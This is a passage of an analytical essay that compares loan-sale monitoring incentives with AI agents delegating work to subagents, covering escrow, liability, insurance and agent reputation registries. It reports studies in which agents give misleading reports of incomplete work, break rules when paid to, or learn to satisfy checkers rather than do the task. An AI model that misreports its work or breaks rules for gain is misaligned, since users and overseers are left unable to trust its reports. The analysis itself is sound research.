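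The evidence from mortgages is much less favourable to loan sales. Keys and co-authors found that mortgages were more likely to default when lenders could securitize them more easily, and that lenders screened better when loans took longer to sell. One reason for the difference may be that a fund buying a corporate loan can question the firm's managers and do its own research, which would be impractical for thousands of home loans.

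### Why sold loans might hold up

**Other loans to the same borrower.** About half of term loans come with a credit line, which the arranger usually keeps. The contracts usually link the two, so a default on one is a default on the other. The credit line gives the arranger a weaker incentive to monitor than a term loan of the same size, because lenders typically recover more of it. Blickle and colleagues cite median recoveries of 95 percent for credit lines and 80 percent for term loans, so a fully drawn line would have to be about four times as large as a term loan for the bank to lose the same amount in a default.

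The 2022 version gives further reasons to doubt this explanation. Buyers often cannot see what else the arranger holds. When one arranger made several loans to a borrower on the same day, only 24 percent of them shared a type of collateral, so checking the collateral for one loan may not protect the others. The explanation also cannot account for the loans whose arranger had almost no exposure left, since those did not do worse either.

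Arrangers often guarantee the borrower a maximum interest rate before they have found buyers, and syndication takes about 45 days. If bad news arrives in that time, the arranger may have to keep what it cannot sell. Blickle and colleagues found that when the price of a borrower's other loans fell by 1 percent during syndication, the arranger was about 1 percentage point less likely to sell the whole loan. The gap in defaults between kept and sold loans also widened. This would explain why kept loans do worse even if arrangers monitor kept and sold loans equally.

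By one estimate, if careless screening raised the default rate of a typical large arranger's borrowers by 10 percentage points, the arranger would lose about $60 million on loans it could not sell, and all the lenders together would lose about $720 million. The risk of being left with unsold loans therefore gives the arranger about the same incentive to screen as holding an 8 percent share of the loans. This may be enough to make it screen borrowers carefully, but it gives the arranger no reason to monitor them after the sale.

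**Reputation.** Among the largest arrangers, a rise of 10 points in the share of a bank's term loans that had missed payments went with a fall of 0.76 points in its market share in the same year. That is more than a quarter of the average market share of 2.74 percent. But fewer than 3 percent of loans in the whole sample ever miss a payment, so a rise of 10 points would be extraordinary. A rise of 1 point corresponds to a loss of about 3 percent of the bank's business. A bank in trouble for other reasons might also lose market share while its loans were going bad. The result contrasts with Gopalan and colleagues' finding, described earlier, that the largest arrangers did not have to keep more of their loans after big bankruptcies.

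Sold loans can default less often than retained loans even if selling a loan reduces monitoring, because arrangers may sell the loans that don't need it. Suppose some borrowers default 4 percent of the time whether or not anyone monitors them, and others default 5 percent of the time if monitored and 10 percent if not. If an arranger sells its loans to the first group and keeps and monitors its loans to the second, 4 percent of the sold loans and 5 percent of the retained loans will default. If it sold the second group's loans too and nobody monitored them, their default rate would double to 10 percent.

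The loans that arrangers sold were riskier than the ones they kept, judging by their average interest margins of 3.9 and 2.1 points. But the sold loans were better documented. In the 2022 version, 81 percent of them had a credit rating for the loan or the borrower, compared with 30 percent of the others. The borrowers on sold loans were also more likely to be private companies, which does not fit Sufi's finding that arrangers keep more of a loan when outsiders know less about the borrower.

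Buyers may therefore have been able to judge these borrowers without much help from the arranger. Arrangers were no less likely to sell their entire stake than the ordinary banks in the same syndicate, which would be odd if the other lenders were relying on the arranger to keep its stake.

Blickle and colleagues cite several studies in which someone else monitors the borrower or the lead bank has other reasons to monitor. Haque, Mayer and Wang found that when a private equity firm owns the borrower, the firm's oversight can replace the bank's. Jiang, Kundu and Xu found that a lead bank with a small stake can profit from renegotiating the loan, which gives it a reason to stay informed. Chen, Lee, Neuhann and Saidi point to universal banks, which combine lending with other financial services and so can monitor more cheaply. In the running example, cutting the cost of monitoring from 0.01 to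 0.003 would reduce the share the bank has to keep from 33 to 10 percent.

### What would tell the explanations apart

The clearest test of monitoring is what happens when the originator's share shrinks after the loan is made, for a reason unrelated to the borrower. For example, a change in capital rules might lead a bank to sell its share of loans it made two years earlier, and economists could compare those loans with similar ones at other banks. Mora's lending limits cannot provide this test because they affect the share the bank takes at the start.

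Other evidence could test each explanation separately. If the arranger's credit line protects the buyers of a term loan, the term loan should become riskier when another bank takes over the credit line. If the arranger's reputation protects them, loans should deteriorate when their arranger decides to leave the syndicated market. If private equity owners do the monitoring, a sale should have a greater effect on borrowers without a private equity owner.

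None of this evidence covers private credit, in which investment funds lend directly to companies. A loan made entirely by such funds never enters the supervisors' register, because none of its lenders is a supervised institution. A fund that keeps the whole loan has the incentive to monitor that the theory recommends, but its manager is investing other people's money, so Holmstrom and Tirole's caveat about bank employees applies to the manager too.

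## What monitoring means when an AI agent hires other agents

A bank that sells a loan still has the job of monitoring the borrower, even though someone else now bears the loss. An AI agent can be in a similar position when it passes part of its task to other agents. An agent here is a language model that uses tools such as web search or a code editor, step by step, until it finishes a task. The agent that passes on work is the delegating agent, and the agents that do the work are its subagents. The user sees the final result, but usually not whether the delegating agent checked the subagents' work.

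### How an agent hands out work

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a typical arrangement. A lead agent reads the user's question, plans the research and starts three to five subagents in parallel. It gives each one an objective, an answer format, advice on tools and sources, and limits on what to cover. The subagents search separately and return condensed findings. The lead agent then either starts more subagents or writes the answer. Once the answer is written, another agent matches its claims to their sources.

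A subagent often knows only what its instructions contain. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system that turns mathematics into proofs a computer can check. Its subagents cannot see the lead agent's conversation, so they work only from the instructions, notes and files that the lead agent selects. Anthropic's early lead agents gave subagents instructions that were too short. When a lead agent asked for research on the semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

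Subagents may be copies of the lead agent, cheaper models from the same firm, or another firm's service. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) describes the Agent2Agent specification, which lets agents on different services find one another and exchange tasks and status updates. The teams that run the agents still have to agree on permissions and what evidence the agents must supply. An agent that delegates to another firm's proprietary service may see only what it sent and what came back.

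### The task as a loan

Most parts of a delegated task have a counterpart in a loan sale.

| Loan sale | Delegated task |
|---|---|
| Loan | Task |
| Originator | Delegating agent, and the firm that runs it |
| Borrower | Subagent |
| Buyer | User |
| Default | Wrong or unusable result |
| Screening | Choosing a subagent and writing its instructions |
| Monitoring | Checking the subagent's work |
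| Cost of monitoring | Computation and delay |
| Retained share | Whatever the delegating party loses if the result fails |

A lead agent can screen its helpers well or badly. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of lead agents, rewards them for consulting the descriptions of the available models before choosing a helper, and counts vague roles such as "help me think" as a failure. A lead agent can also divide the task differently to make later checking easier, which a bank cannot do with a borrower. The instructions in *MS-Eval* (2026) tell the lead agent to delegate only work that produces something it can verify independently. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes that the agent keep splitting a task until a test, a proof or some other available check covers each part.

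The effort needed to check an agent's work varies widely. A check takes microseconds when a program can test the requirement directly, as in *Signed but Not Safe* (2026). *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) ranks five kinds of check, from automatic tests down to judgment by a second model and, last, a person's approval. Many of the tasks users most want to hand over, such as open-ended research, have no automatic test.

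Delegation itself is also expensive and can be slow. Anthropic found that its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as a chat. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) found that teams wrote better programs than a single agent but cost three to seven times as much. Teams whose lead agent waited for its workers took 3.5 to 3.8 times as long.

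A bank's monitoring can stop a borrower from neglecting the project, but checking a subagent's finished work only finds errors, which someone must then repair. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) therefore includes the cost of redoing a task in the cost of delegating it. If a subagent succeeds 80 percent of the time, checking its work and repairing three quarters of the failures raises the success rate to 95 percent.

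### Where the match fails

A loan buyer who expects no monitoring offers a lower price, 1.04 instead of 1.07 in the running example, so the originator bears the cost of its neglect when it sells the loan. A user on a flat monthly subscription to an AI agent, by contrast, pays the same whether or not the agent checks its subagents on a particular task, and can only respond later by cancelling.

A fee paid in advance is like the price of a sold loan. The firm keeps it whatever happens next, so the fee gives it no reason to check the work. If the user pays only for a result that works, the firm could lose the fee, which gives it a reason to check, as keeping a share of a loan does for a lender.

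A loan default is also easier to notice than a bad answer from an agent, because the buyer of the loan knows when a payment has not arrived. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that 75 percent of failures raised no error and produced a plausible-looking but unusable response. A user who never discovers the failure will not ask for a refund or change supplier.

The firm that runs an agent usually has the money at stake, but the agent does the checking. The firm decides which models to use, how much computation to allow and whether to include a checking step. Its reasons to pay for checking are commercial, and competition can weaken them. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents competing on price and speed may skip expensive checks. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) models a related problem, in which the hired party secretly chooses how capable a model to use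 and how many tokens to spend. The paper derives the best payment rule for the client, but its main model assumes that verification costs nothing, whereas the problem in a loan sale arises because monitoring is costly.

### The firm's incentive and the agent's behaviour

An agent with nothing to lose can still check its subagents' work because its training or instructions lead it to. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on a family of open-source models, describes recorded sessions of coding agents that could each assign one piece of work to a subagent. The instructions told the delegating agent to verify the important details in the subagent's report before relying on them. A firm with a lot at stake would add such an instruction, but a firm with nothing at stake might also copy it.

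Experiments by Samway and colleagues show how much the instructions matter. Some lead agents could keep working while their subagents did. Under minimal instructions, these leads often acted on partial results or ended the task before the subagents had finished, and their teams scored about 6 points lower than teams whose lead had to wait. The gap closed when the instructions told the lead to collect every report first, even though the consequences of failure stayed the same.

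*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) points out that training may teach an agent what its supervisor accepts instead of how to do the task. A subagent trained this way would produce work that passes the delegating agent's check, and a delegating agent trained this way would produce checks that look thorough to the user.

Language models respond to incentives in some experiments. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes work by Kirshner and colleagues in which models played both sides of a contract. The models preferred enforceable incentive contracts to arrangements based on trust, and came closer to the theory's predictions when they deliberated more. But the payoffs were part of the experiment's set-up. A firm's possible losses affect a deployed agent only if the agent's training or instructions reflect them.

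Checking can therefore fail because the firm will not pay for it, or because the agent does it badly even when the firm pays. Banks have the second problem with loan officers, who do not share the bank's losses. A larger stake for the firm directly solves only the first problem, though it gives the firm a reason to work on the second.

### How much must be at stake

Suppose a check costs $2 and raises the chance of a correct result from 0.80 to 0.95. (The dollar amounts here are illustrative and do not describe any measured system.) Checking saves the delegating party 0.15 of whatever it would lose on a failure, so it checks only if that loss is at least

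2 / 0.15 = $13.33.

This is the incentive constraint from the loan example, with a dollar loss in place of the originator's share of the difference between repayment and default. If the user pays $10 only for a correct result, the firm needs another $3.33 at risk, perhaps in future business. If each repair costs $4, the firm must stand to lose $17.33, because it pays for a repair 15 percent of the time. If users notice only one failure in four, the firm must lose $53 for each failure they notice.

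A task may pass through several firms. Consider three firms that can each spend $2 on a check that raises the success rate of their own part from 0.80 to 0.95. For the check to be worth making, each firm must stand to lose $13.33 if its part fails. Together, the three firms need $40 at risk to support $6 of checking.

Each tier needs to bear some of the loss when its subcontractor fails, so that it has a reason to monitor. In the chains that Tomašev and colleagues describe, each agent answers to its client for its subcontractor's work and then seeks compensation from the subcontractor. A firm that recovers its whole loss this way has no more reason to check the work than a bank has to monitor a loan after buying a credit default swap on it.

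Often nobody can tell which part failed, so every tier loses money when the whole task fails. In every row of the table but the last, the task succeeds only if all three parts do. In the last row, one tier rechecks a result that others have already checked.

| What the $2 check covers | Increase in the chance of success | Smallest loss that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| One part, with the loss tied to that part | 0.15 | $13 |
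| One of three parts, if the other two tiers check theirs | 0.135 | $15 |
| One of three parts, if the other two tiers do not | 0.096 | $21 |
| A result that earlier tiers have already checked | 0.02 | $100 |

With $15 at risk in each tier, all three will check when each expects the others to. None will when each expects the others not to, because making one part reliable achieves little if the other two may fail anyway.

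The last row shows the opposite problem. Earlier checks have already caught most of the errors, so the last tier needs $100 at risk before it has reason to make the same $2 check. That incentive makes sense only if a correct result is worth at least $100. If the result is worth less, it is better for the last tier not to check again.

A better subagent can also make the final result worse. Suppose the firm would lose $20 on a failure, and checking always gets three quarters of the errors repaired. If the subagent succeeds 80 percent of the time, checking saves the firm $3, which is more than it costs, so the firm checks and the user gets a correct result 95 percent of the time. If the firm switches to a subagent that succeeds 90 percent of the time, checking saves only $1.50, which is less than it costs, so the firm stops checking and the user gets a correct result 90 percent of the time.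 *Delegation and Verification Under AI* finds more generally that small differences in ability can cause an abrupt switch between checked and unchecked delegation.

### Whether agents check, and how well

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) sorts failures into three groups, one of which covers failures of verification. The classification is based on close analysis of 150 records of agents working together, and the full dataset has more than 1,600 annotated records from seven software frameworks. The paper also reports that using several agents often brought only minimal gains on popular benchmarks.

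*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the classification to records of its own agents. Verification mistakes made up 23.5 percent of the failures, including checking too little or not at all (8.2 percent) and approving a wrong output (9.1 percent). Approving a wrong output was much more common in runs that failed.

| Model | Failed runs with an incorrect verification | Successful runs with an incorrect verification |
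|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Part of the gap follows from the definitions, because an agent that approves a wrong final answer counts as having both failed and verified incorrectly. The figures still show that many agents check and reach the wrong conclusion. Giving someone more to lose would fix that only if they responded by spending money or effort on a better check.

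A delegating agent can also save effort by trusting the subagent's own account. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9 percent of runs. Depending on the model, between 59 and 96 percent of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. The study examined agents' reports on their own work, which is what a delegating agent would receive, but did not test how a delegating agent would respond.

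A report can mislead even when every detail in it is true. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that merged code, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported that it had finished. It had pushed to the wrong branch, so the change was not delivered. A delegating agent would not have found this mistake by rerunning the tests.

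The software that coordinates agents does not usually fill this gap. According to *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026), it confirms that a subagent followed the procedure and declared itself finished, but not that the output is correct. Krishnamaneni and Kurni reviewed the documentation of four widely available frameworks and likewise concluded that the developer still has to supply a rule for accepting a result. Some developers do supply one. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) describes a system that compiles, reviews and tests each translation whether or not the worker reports success, because workers sometimes repeatedly claim to have finished when they have not.

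How agents are connected affects how far an error travels. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment that introduced faults into the messages between agents over 29,000 runs. Teams without a hierarchy still completed 53 percent of their tasks, because the correct information could arrive by another route. Teams arranged in a sequence or under a lead agent completed about 3 percent. Of the failures, 21 percent gave no immediate signal. A lead agent that passes on whatever it receives is therefore a weak point.

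Other figures suggest that a central coordinator helps. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites an error amplification factor of 17.2 for agents that work independently and 4.4 for a team with a coordinator. However, the 17.2 may measure the extra computation that coordination failures cause rather than wrong results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), the source of the figures, defines a separate factor for each, and a team can fail 17.2 times as often as a single agent only if the single agent fails less than 6 percent of the time. If the figures were ratios of failure rates and the coordinator's checks explained the whole difference, the coordinator would catch about three quarters of the errors.

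### When the checker makes the same mistake

Subagents can fail together, as a bank's borrowers can in a recession, because they rely on the same faulty document or are copies of one model with the same blind spot. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that a lead agent can contain one worker's error by comparing its result with independent evidence, but spreads an error to every worker if it gives them all the same false premise.

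Krishnamaneni and Kurni calculate how this changes the value of a check. In their model, nine workers vote on a yes-or-no question. Each is wrong 20 percent of the time in ordinary cases, but in one case out of ten a shared failure raises that to 80 or 90 percent. A verifier that is wrong 2 percent of the time can replace the majority's answer, but it checks only about a quarter of the cases. The table gives the percentage of final answers that are wrong.

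| Which cases the verifier checks | Workers wrong 80% of the time in a shared failure | Workers wrong 90% of the time in a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.57 | 11.75 |
| A random selection | 9.06 | 9.41 |
| Those with the closest votes | 7.93 | 9.98 |
| Those where a check is expected to help most | 7.93 | 6.73 |

In the right-hand column, a delegating agent does better to check cases at random than to follow the natural strategy of checking those where its subagents disagree, because unanimous answers are wrong 24 percent of the time. With errors that severe, the workers often agree because they have all made the same mistake.

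The verifier in the table stays reliable even when the workers become unreliable. If it checked every case, it would cut the error rate from 11.57 to 2 percent, and a $2 check would be worth making if an error would cost at least $21. If the verifier always failed along with the workers, checking every case would raise the error rate slightly, to 11.80 percent. Paying for checks would then not be worthwhile at any stake.

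These calculations use hypothetical votes, and shared failures in a real system may be rarer or milder. But Samway and colleagues did observe diminishing returns with working agents. Their subagents checked a program that the lead agent had written, and using more than four brought little further improvement because the extra verifiers learned little new about the program. When the verifiers were a much cheaper model than the lead, the finished programs cost more and were no better than those the lead agent wrote alone.

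## Which of the conditions an AI agent can meet

A retained share, a promise to cover losses and a reputation all give a bank an incentive to monitor the loans it sells, because its owners want to avoid losing money. When an AI agent delegates work, the loss could fall on the agent or on the firm that runs it, and the two respond to losses differently.

### Whether an agent responds to losses

A stake can motivate an agent directly only if the agent behaves differently when it has something to lose. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* tests this with a two-agent game. Each agent chooses among several options, one of which is secretly unsafe, and only the other agent can check which one it is. Running the check means giving up 0.35 points that the checking agent could earn on a question of its own. If both agents then choose well, the team earns 1 point to divide.

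In one version, the experimenters scripted the partner so that the team succeeded only if the agent paid for the check. An agent that cares only about its own points should pay when its share of the team's point exceeds 0.35 plus the price of the check. At a price of 0.10, it needs a 45 percent share. The team as a whole gains from the check at any price below 0.65.

| How often the model checked | Checking loses it 0.05 | It breaks even | Checking gains it 0.05 |
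|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | Over 99% |

Close to the threshold, these models behaved much like the bank in the theory of loan sales, but Claude Fable 5 did not. It checked in 98 percent of the cases where checking lost it points, although it had worked out the payoffs correctly. In its explanations, it sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave priority to sparing its partner an unsafe choice. Opus also checked in 46 percent of all the cases where checking lost it points, far more often than it did near the threshold, so it was not deciding by payoffs alone either.

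An agent that pays for its own checks would not need a stake, but this diligence did not carry over to another version of the same game. When both agents played freely, Fable checked 56 percent of the time if checks were free and 6 percent of the time if they cost 0.15. Its team never succeeded, whatever the cost of a check.

Experiments on rule-breaking also suggest that incentives can make agents behave worse. In one scenario of *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), seven models never broke the rules in control runs. When they had an economic incentive to break them, they did so at rates from 33 percent for Qwen3-Max to 67 percent for GPT-5.4. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) found that models playing repeated social dilemmas often gave up moral behaviour when it lowered their own payoff.

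The payoffs were part of the set-up, as in the experiments described earlier. A firm that would lose $13 on a failure can tell its agent that the failure costs $1,000, or not mention losses at all, and the client usually cannot see what the agent was told.

A firm can also accidentally remove an agent's habit of checking. The experimenters let a program rewrite the instructions of Muse Spark 1.1 to raise its score. The team's success rate rose from 22 to 100 percent, while the share of decisions in which it checked fell from 51 to 0.3 percent. The unsafe option had always been the one that looked best, so the new instructions led the model to avoid that option without checking. The success rate fell to 12.5 percent when the experimenters removed this pattern and to zero when they reversed it. A client who looked only at results would have thought the new instructions were an improvement until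 conditions changed. A different way of tuning, which gives credit for a check only when it changes the outcome, preserved the checking in all five models tested.

### Who can put up a stake

An agent can hold money in practice, because blockchain payments require only tokens and a cryptographic key, and software can control both. Legally, though, the money belongs to the person or company behind the agent.

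Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose to change this by creating "A-corps", companies that humans own and AI agents run. An A-corp could hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. Agents need money and computing power whatever their goals are, so the agents running an A-corp that risked paying damages would have a reason to be careful even if none of them cared about the law. The argument works best for agents whose goals outlast a single task. A subagent that shuts down after delivering its report loses nothing if the A-corp pays damages a year later. Arbel and colleagues expect the managing agents to audit their subagents for this reason, and expect A-corps that audit badly to run out of money. That would take time, and clients would bear some of the losses in the meantime.

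The systems that exist rely on escrow, in which a neutral holder keeps the payment until the work is done. Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, describe a contract between software agents that works this way:

1. The client locks the fee in the contract.
2. The provider submits its work.
3. An evaluator, named at the start, releases the fee to the provider or returns it to the client.
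4. If the evaluator does nothing by a set date, anyone can trigger a refund to the client.

BlockEden.xyz (2026), a vendor's blog, reported in April that versions were already running on several blockchains, including Arbitrum and BNB Chain.

Escrow delays the provider's payment, as the contracts for mortgage lenders described earlier do, but it requires no deposit from the provider. The client supplies all the money, so the provider can lose at most the fee and the cost of its work. In one of the standard's examples, the client also hands over capital for the provider to convert into another currency. As the example is written, a provider that takes the capital and never submits anything keeps the capital, and the client recovers only the service fee.

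The evaluator also has an incentive problem. The standard's reference code can pay the evaluator a percentage of the fee, but only when the evaluator approves the work. Suppose 100 jobs each pay $100, one in five is bad, the evaluator earns 3 percent, and a proper check costs $2. An evaluator that approves everything without checking makes $300. One that checks every job and rejects the bad ones earns $240 and spends $200 on checks, leaving $40. Developers in the *ERC-8183* forum thread replaced the percentage with a fixed fee per evaluation, in a version running on a test network. With a fixed fee, the evaluator would lose nothing by rejecting bad work, but it would still save $2 by skipping a check.

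An evaluator would have more reason to check honestly if it lost a deposit after a bad decision. One contributor to the *ERC-8183* discussion proposed such deposits and noted that the loss must exceed the gain from corruption. The loss must also be large enough to make honest checking worth the effort, which is harder to achieve when most mistakes go undiscovered. The version then on the test network required no deposit, and CryptoSlate reports that no staking scheme has become a settled standard for commerce between agents.

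Agents that cannot afford a deposit could share one. *AgentCity* (2026) proposes pools in which several agents contribute to a single stake for a task. If ten agents contribute equally and one of them does the work, that agent bears only a tenth of any loss. To expose it to the $13.33 loss that justified a $2 check in the earlier example, the pool would have to stake $133. The other nine would have a reason to watch the worker if they could see what it was doing.

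Few agents on public blockchains earn enough yet for these conditions to matter. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) traced payments to registered agents on the Base blockchain. Among agents whose payments they could attribute, the median had received $0.70 and the average was $16.74. An agent that stood to lose $0.70 would have reason to spend at most about 10 cents on a check that raised its chance of success by 15 percentage points.

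For now, then, only the firm can bear a stake, and the draft escrow standard does not require it to post one.

### Making the firm answer for its agent

Recourse does not require the agent to own anything, because the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, already makes one party liable for another's conduct. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) distinguishes two routes to liability. Under vicarious liability, the principal (the party on whose behalf the agent acts) can owe compensation for harm the agent causes within the scope of the relationship, even if the agent departed from its instructions. Under negligent supervision, the principal is liable for failing to train or supervise the agent properly. It is still uncertain how far courts will apply these rules to software. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) proposes a comparable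 rule for firms that design, deploy and supervise AI agents.

The two routes give a firm different incentives to check. Suppose again that a $2 check raises the chance of a correct result from 0.80 to 0.95. A firm that is liable for every failure checks if damages are at least $13.33. A firm that is liable only when it failed to check can avoid a 20 percent chance of paying damages by checking, so it checks if damages are at least $10. The negligence rule gives the stronger incentive, but the client bears the loss from failures that occur despite a proper check, and the court needs evidence of whether the firm checked.

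In an early case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held a firm liable for what its software told a customer. The airline's website chatbot had wrongly said that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about C$812. The chatbot only answered questions and hired no other agents. The customer also had a screenshot to prove what it had told him, and the airline could afford to pay.

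A chain of agents makes all of this harder. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) describes a bank whose agent may rely on another company's model, a data provider, a wallet operator and further agents, each with its own suppliers. Arbel and colleagues imagine a user who asks an assistant to improve a home internet connection. A swarm of agents from several companies does this by connecting to a defence contractor's network. By the time investigators arrive, some of those agents no longer exist, and no company admits to running the one that approved the plan. Without what Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identification, which ties each action to a responsible human, the client does not know whom to sue.

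A firm can also offer recourse in its contract. Banks kept their promises to loan buyers unwritten mainly to avoid capital requirements, and a software firm that guarantees its agent's work has no such reason to leave its promise unwritten. Under the draft escrow standard, a client whose evaluator wrongly approves the work has no recourse within the system, because the evaluator's decision is final and the contract has no procedure for disputes.

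### Firms that cannot pay

Liability motivates a firm only up to the value of what it owns. A firm with too few assets to compensate its victims is called judgment-proof. Suppose a failure would cost the client $100, the firm has $5, and a $2 check would lower the chance of failure by 15 percentage points. The check would reduce the firm's expected payment by only 15 percent of $5, or $0.75, so the firm would not run it, however much it would legally owe after a failure.

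This matters because small firms can build agents cheaply on other companies' models. *Governing AI Agents* adds that a stricter standard of care for specialised agents might discourage well-resourced companies from offering them, and leave the work to companies with fewer resources and less reliable products.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls this the standard case for compulsory insurance. A judgment-proof firm does not want to insure against claims it could not pay, so the law has to require insurance. The premium then makes the firm pay for expected losses in advance. In the example, an insurer that covers the full $100 should charge about $20 per task if the firm does not check and about $5 if it does, so spending $2 on checking saves the firm about $15 in premiums.

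The saving disappears if the insurer cannot tell whether the firm checks. The premium is then the same either way, so the firm does not check, and the insurer has to charge $20 to break even. Insurance with a flat premium is worse for monitoring than no insurance, because the firm no longer has even its own $5 to lose. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that liability insurance for agents likewise creates moral hazard unless it is tied to how the firm constrains and checks its system, and suggests that insurers use logs of an agent's interactions to set premiums.

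### What insurers offer

In 2026, some insurers were adding exclusions for losses caused by AI to ordinary business policies, while others were selling cover designed for agents. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) describes a commercial property firm that tried to insure its AI agent as a regular employee and had to buy a special policy instead.

*Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, November 2026) describes a policy for American businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf. It pays when an AI tool exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval, or produces inaccurate or unsafe output, and it covers both the business's own losses and claims by others. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* gives the starting date as January 1, 2027, so the policy has no claims record yet. A delegating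 agent's checks should catch output errors, but a firm insured against those errors has less reason to pay for checks unless the insurer requires them or takes them into account in the premium.

Some insurers inspect clients before insuring them. According to Newsmax, the specialist insurer Armilla tests a client's models for weaknesses and assesses how the client manages risk, and it declines to cover some work, such as medical diagnosis. This inspection resembles a bank's screening of a borrower. It shows that the firm could check its agents, but not that it will keep doing so once insured.

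Harbor, a start-up in San Francisco, has raised $10 million to monitor every agent a company runs, block harmful actions before they happen and back the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). This is close to Holmstrom and Tirole's certifier, because Harbor would lose money if it monitored badly. Its plans are untested, and $10 million would not cover many large losses.

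Insurance can also substitute for capital that a young firm lacks. The reinsurer Munich Re sells a product called aiSure that backs a developer's guarantee of how well its system performs. Gadget's *aiSure insures against AI errors*, about the product's launch in South Africa, quotes the local underwriter on its appeal to a small vendor that could not otherwise convince a bank to use its model. The client then has recourse to a company that can pay, even if the vendor cannot. The product is meant for systems that make decisions without review by the vendor's or the client's staff. If a person does review the output, the loss falls under professional indemnity insurance.

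### Records, names and copies

In Winton and Yerramilli's model, reputation keeps a bank monitoring only if the bank has a lasting identity, a record that depends on its effort, and future business to lose. Established AI companies can have all three. Whether an agent can have them separately from the company is less clear. The most ambitious attempt so far to give agents their own records has not gone well.

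De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) drafted *ERC-8004*, a standard for public registries on Ethereum that would let agents from different organisations find and assess one another. One registry gives each agent an identity, a second collects clients' feedback, and a third is meant to hold independent checks of an agent's work. The first two went live in January 2026. Xiong and colleagues examined every entry up to May 13 on the three blockchains with the most activity.

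| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Feedback with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers who appear to be coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
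| Median cost of pushing a score past 90 out of 100 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The study classed reviewers as coordinated when the money in their accounts originally came from the same source. This could include strangers funded through the same intermediary, so the figures may be too high. But the largest groups also worked through long lists of agents, giving the same scores and labels, which looks more like automated reviewing than feedback from satisfied customers.

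The scores would be easy to manipulate even if every reviewer so far had been honest. The registry reports a simple average and accepts almost any number as a rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its score to zero. Anyone except the agent's registered owner or operator can post a rating, and an owner can get around this rule by opening another account.

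Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median, limiting each reviewer's influence and requiring proof of payment. Requiring proof of payment would help less than it seems to, because an operator can pay its own agent from a second account and get the money back. *AgentValve* (2026) instead proposes using the links between agents to limit the influence of fake accounts. An attacker can create a thousand accounts that vouch for one another, but they must share the trust that honest agents have extended to the attacker's part of the network.

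Identities are also easy to create. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created nearly half of all registered agents. A registry can't easily deter agents from starting again under a new name, so clients have to treat newcomers with suspicion, and new but honest agents struggle to find work. Tomašev and colleagues propose letting new agents in gradually. An agent with little history would have a cap on the value of its transactions and more supervision. These limits would relax as it gained signed credentials from other agents, each for a specific kind of work.

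An agent's registered identity may also stay the same after its owner or model changes. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* makes each identity a token that its owner can transfer, so a buyer can acquire a good record along with the name. The registration file, which the owner can update, has no required field for the underlying model. An AI developer pointed this out in the standard's forum thread, since an agent can behave very differently after its model changes. Suppose an agent has succeeded in 950 of 1,000 tasks and its operator switches to a cheaper model that succeeds 80 percent of the time. After another 100 tasks, the agent's lifetime success rate would still be 93.6 percent.

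One AI agent can run as thousands of copies, so if the copies share a record, it builds up quickly. If a result is right 95 percent of the time with checking and 80 percent without, a few tasks are not enough to tell whether the agent checks. Over 100 independent tasks, an agent that checks has 12 or fewer failures more than 99 percent of the time, while one that does not check has so few only 3 percent of the time. A lead arranger might need years to accumulate as much evidence. However, copies of one model tend to fail on the same tasks, so 100 of their results are less informative than 100 independent ones, and the record includes only the failures that clients notice.

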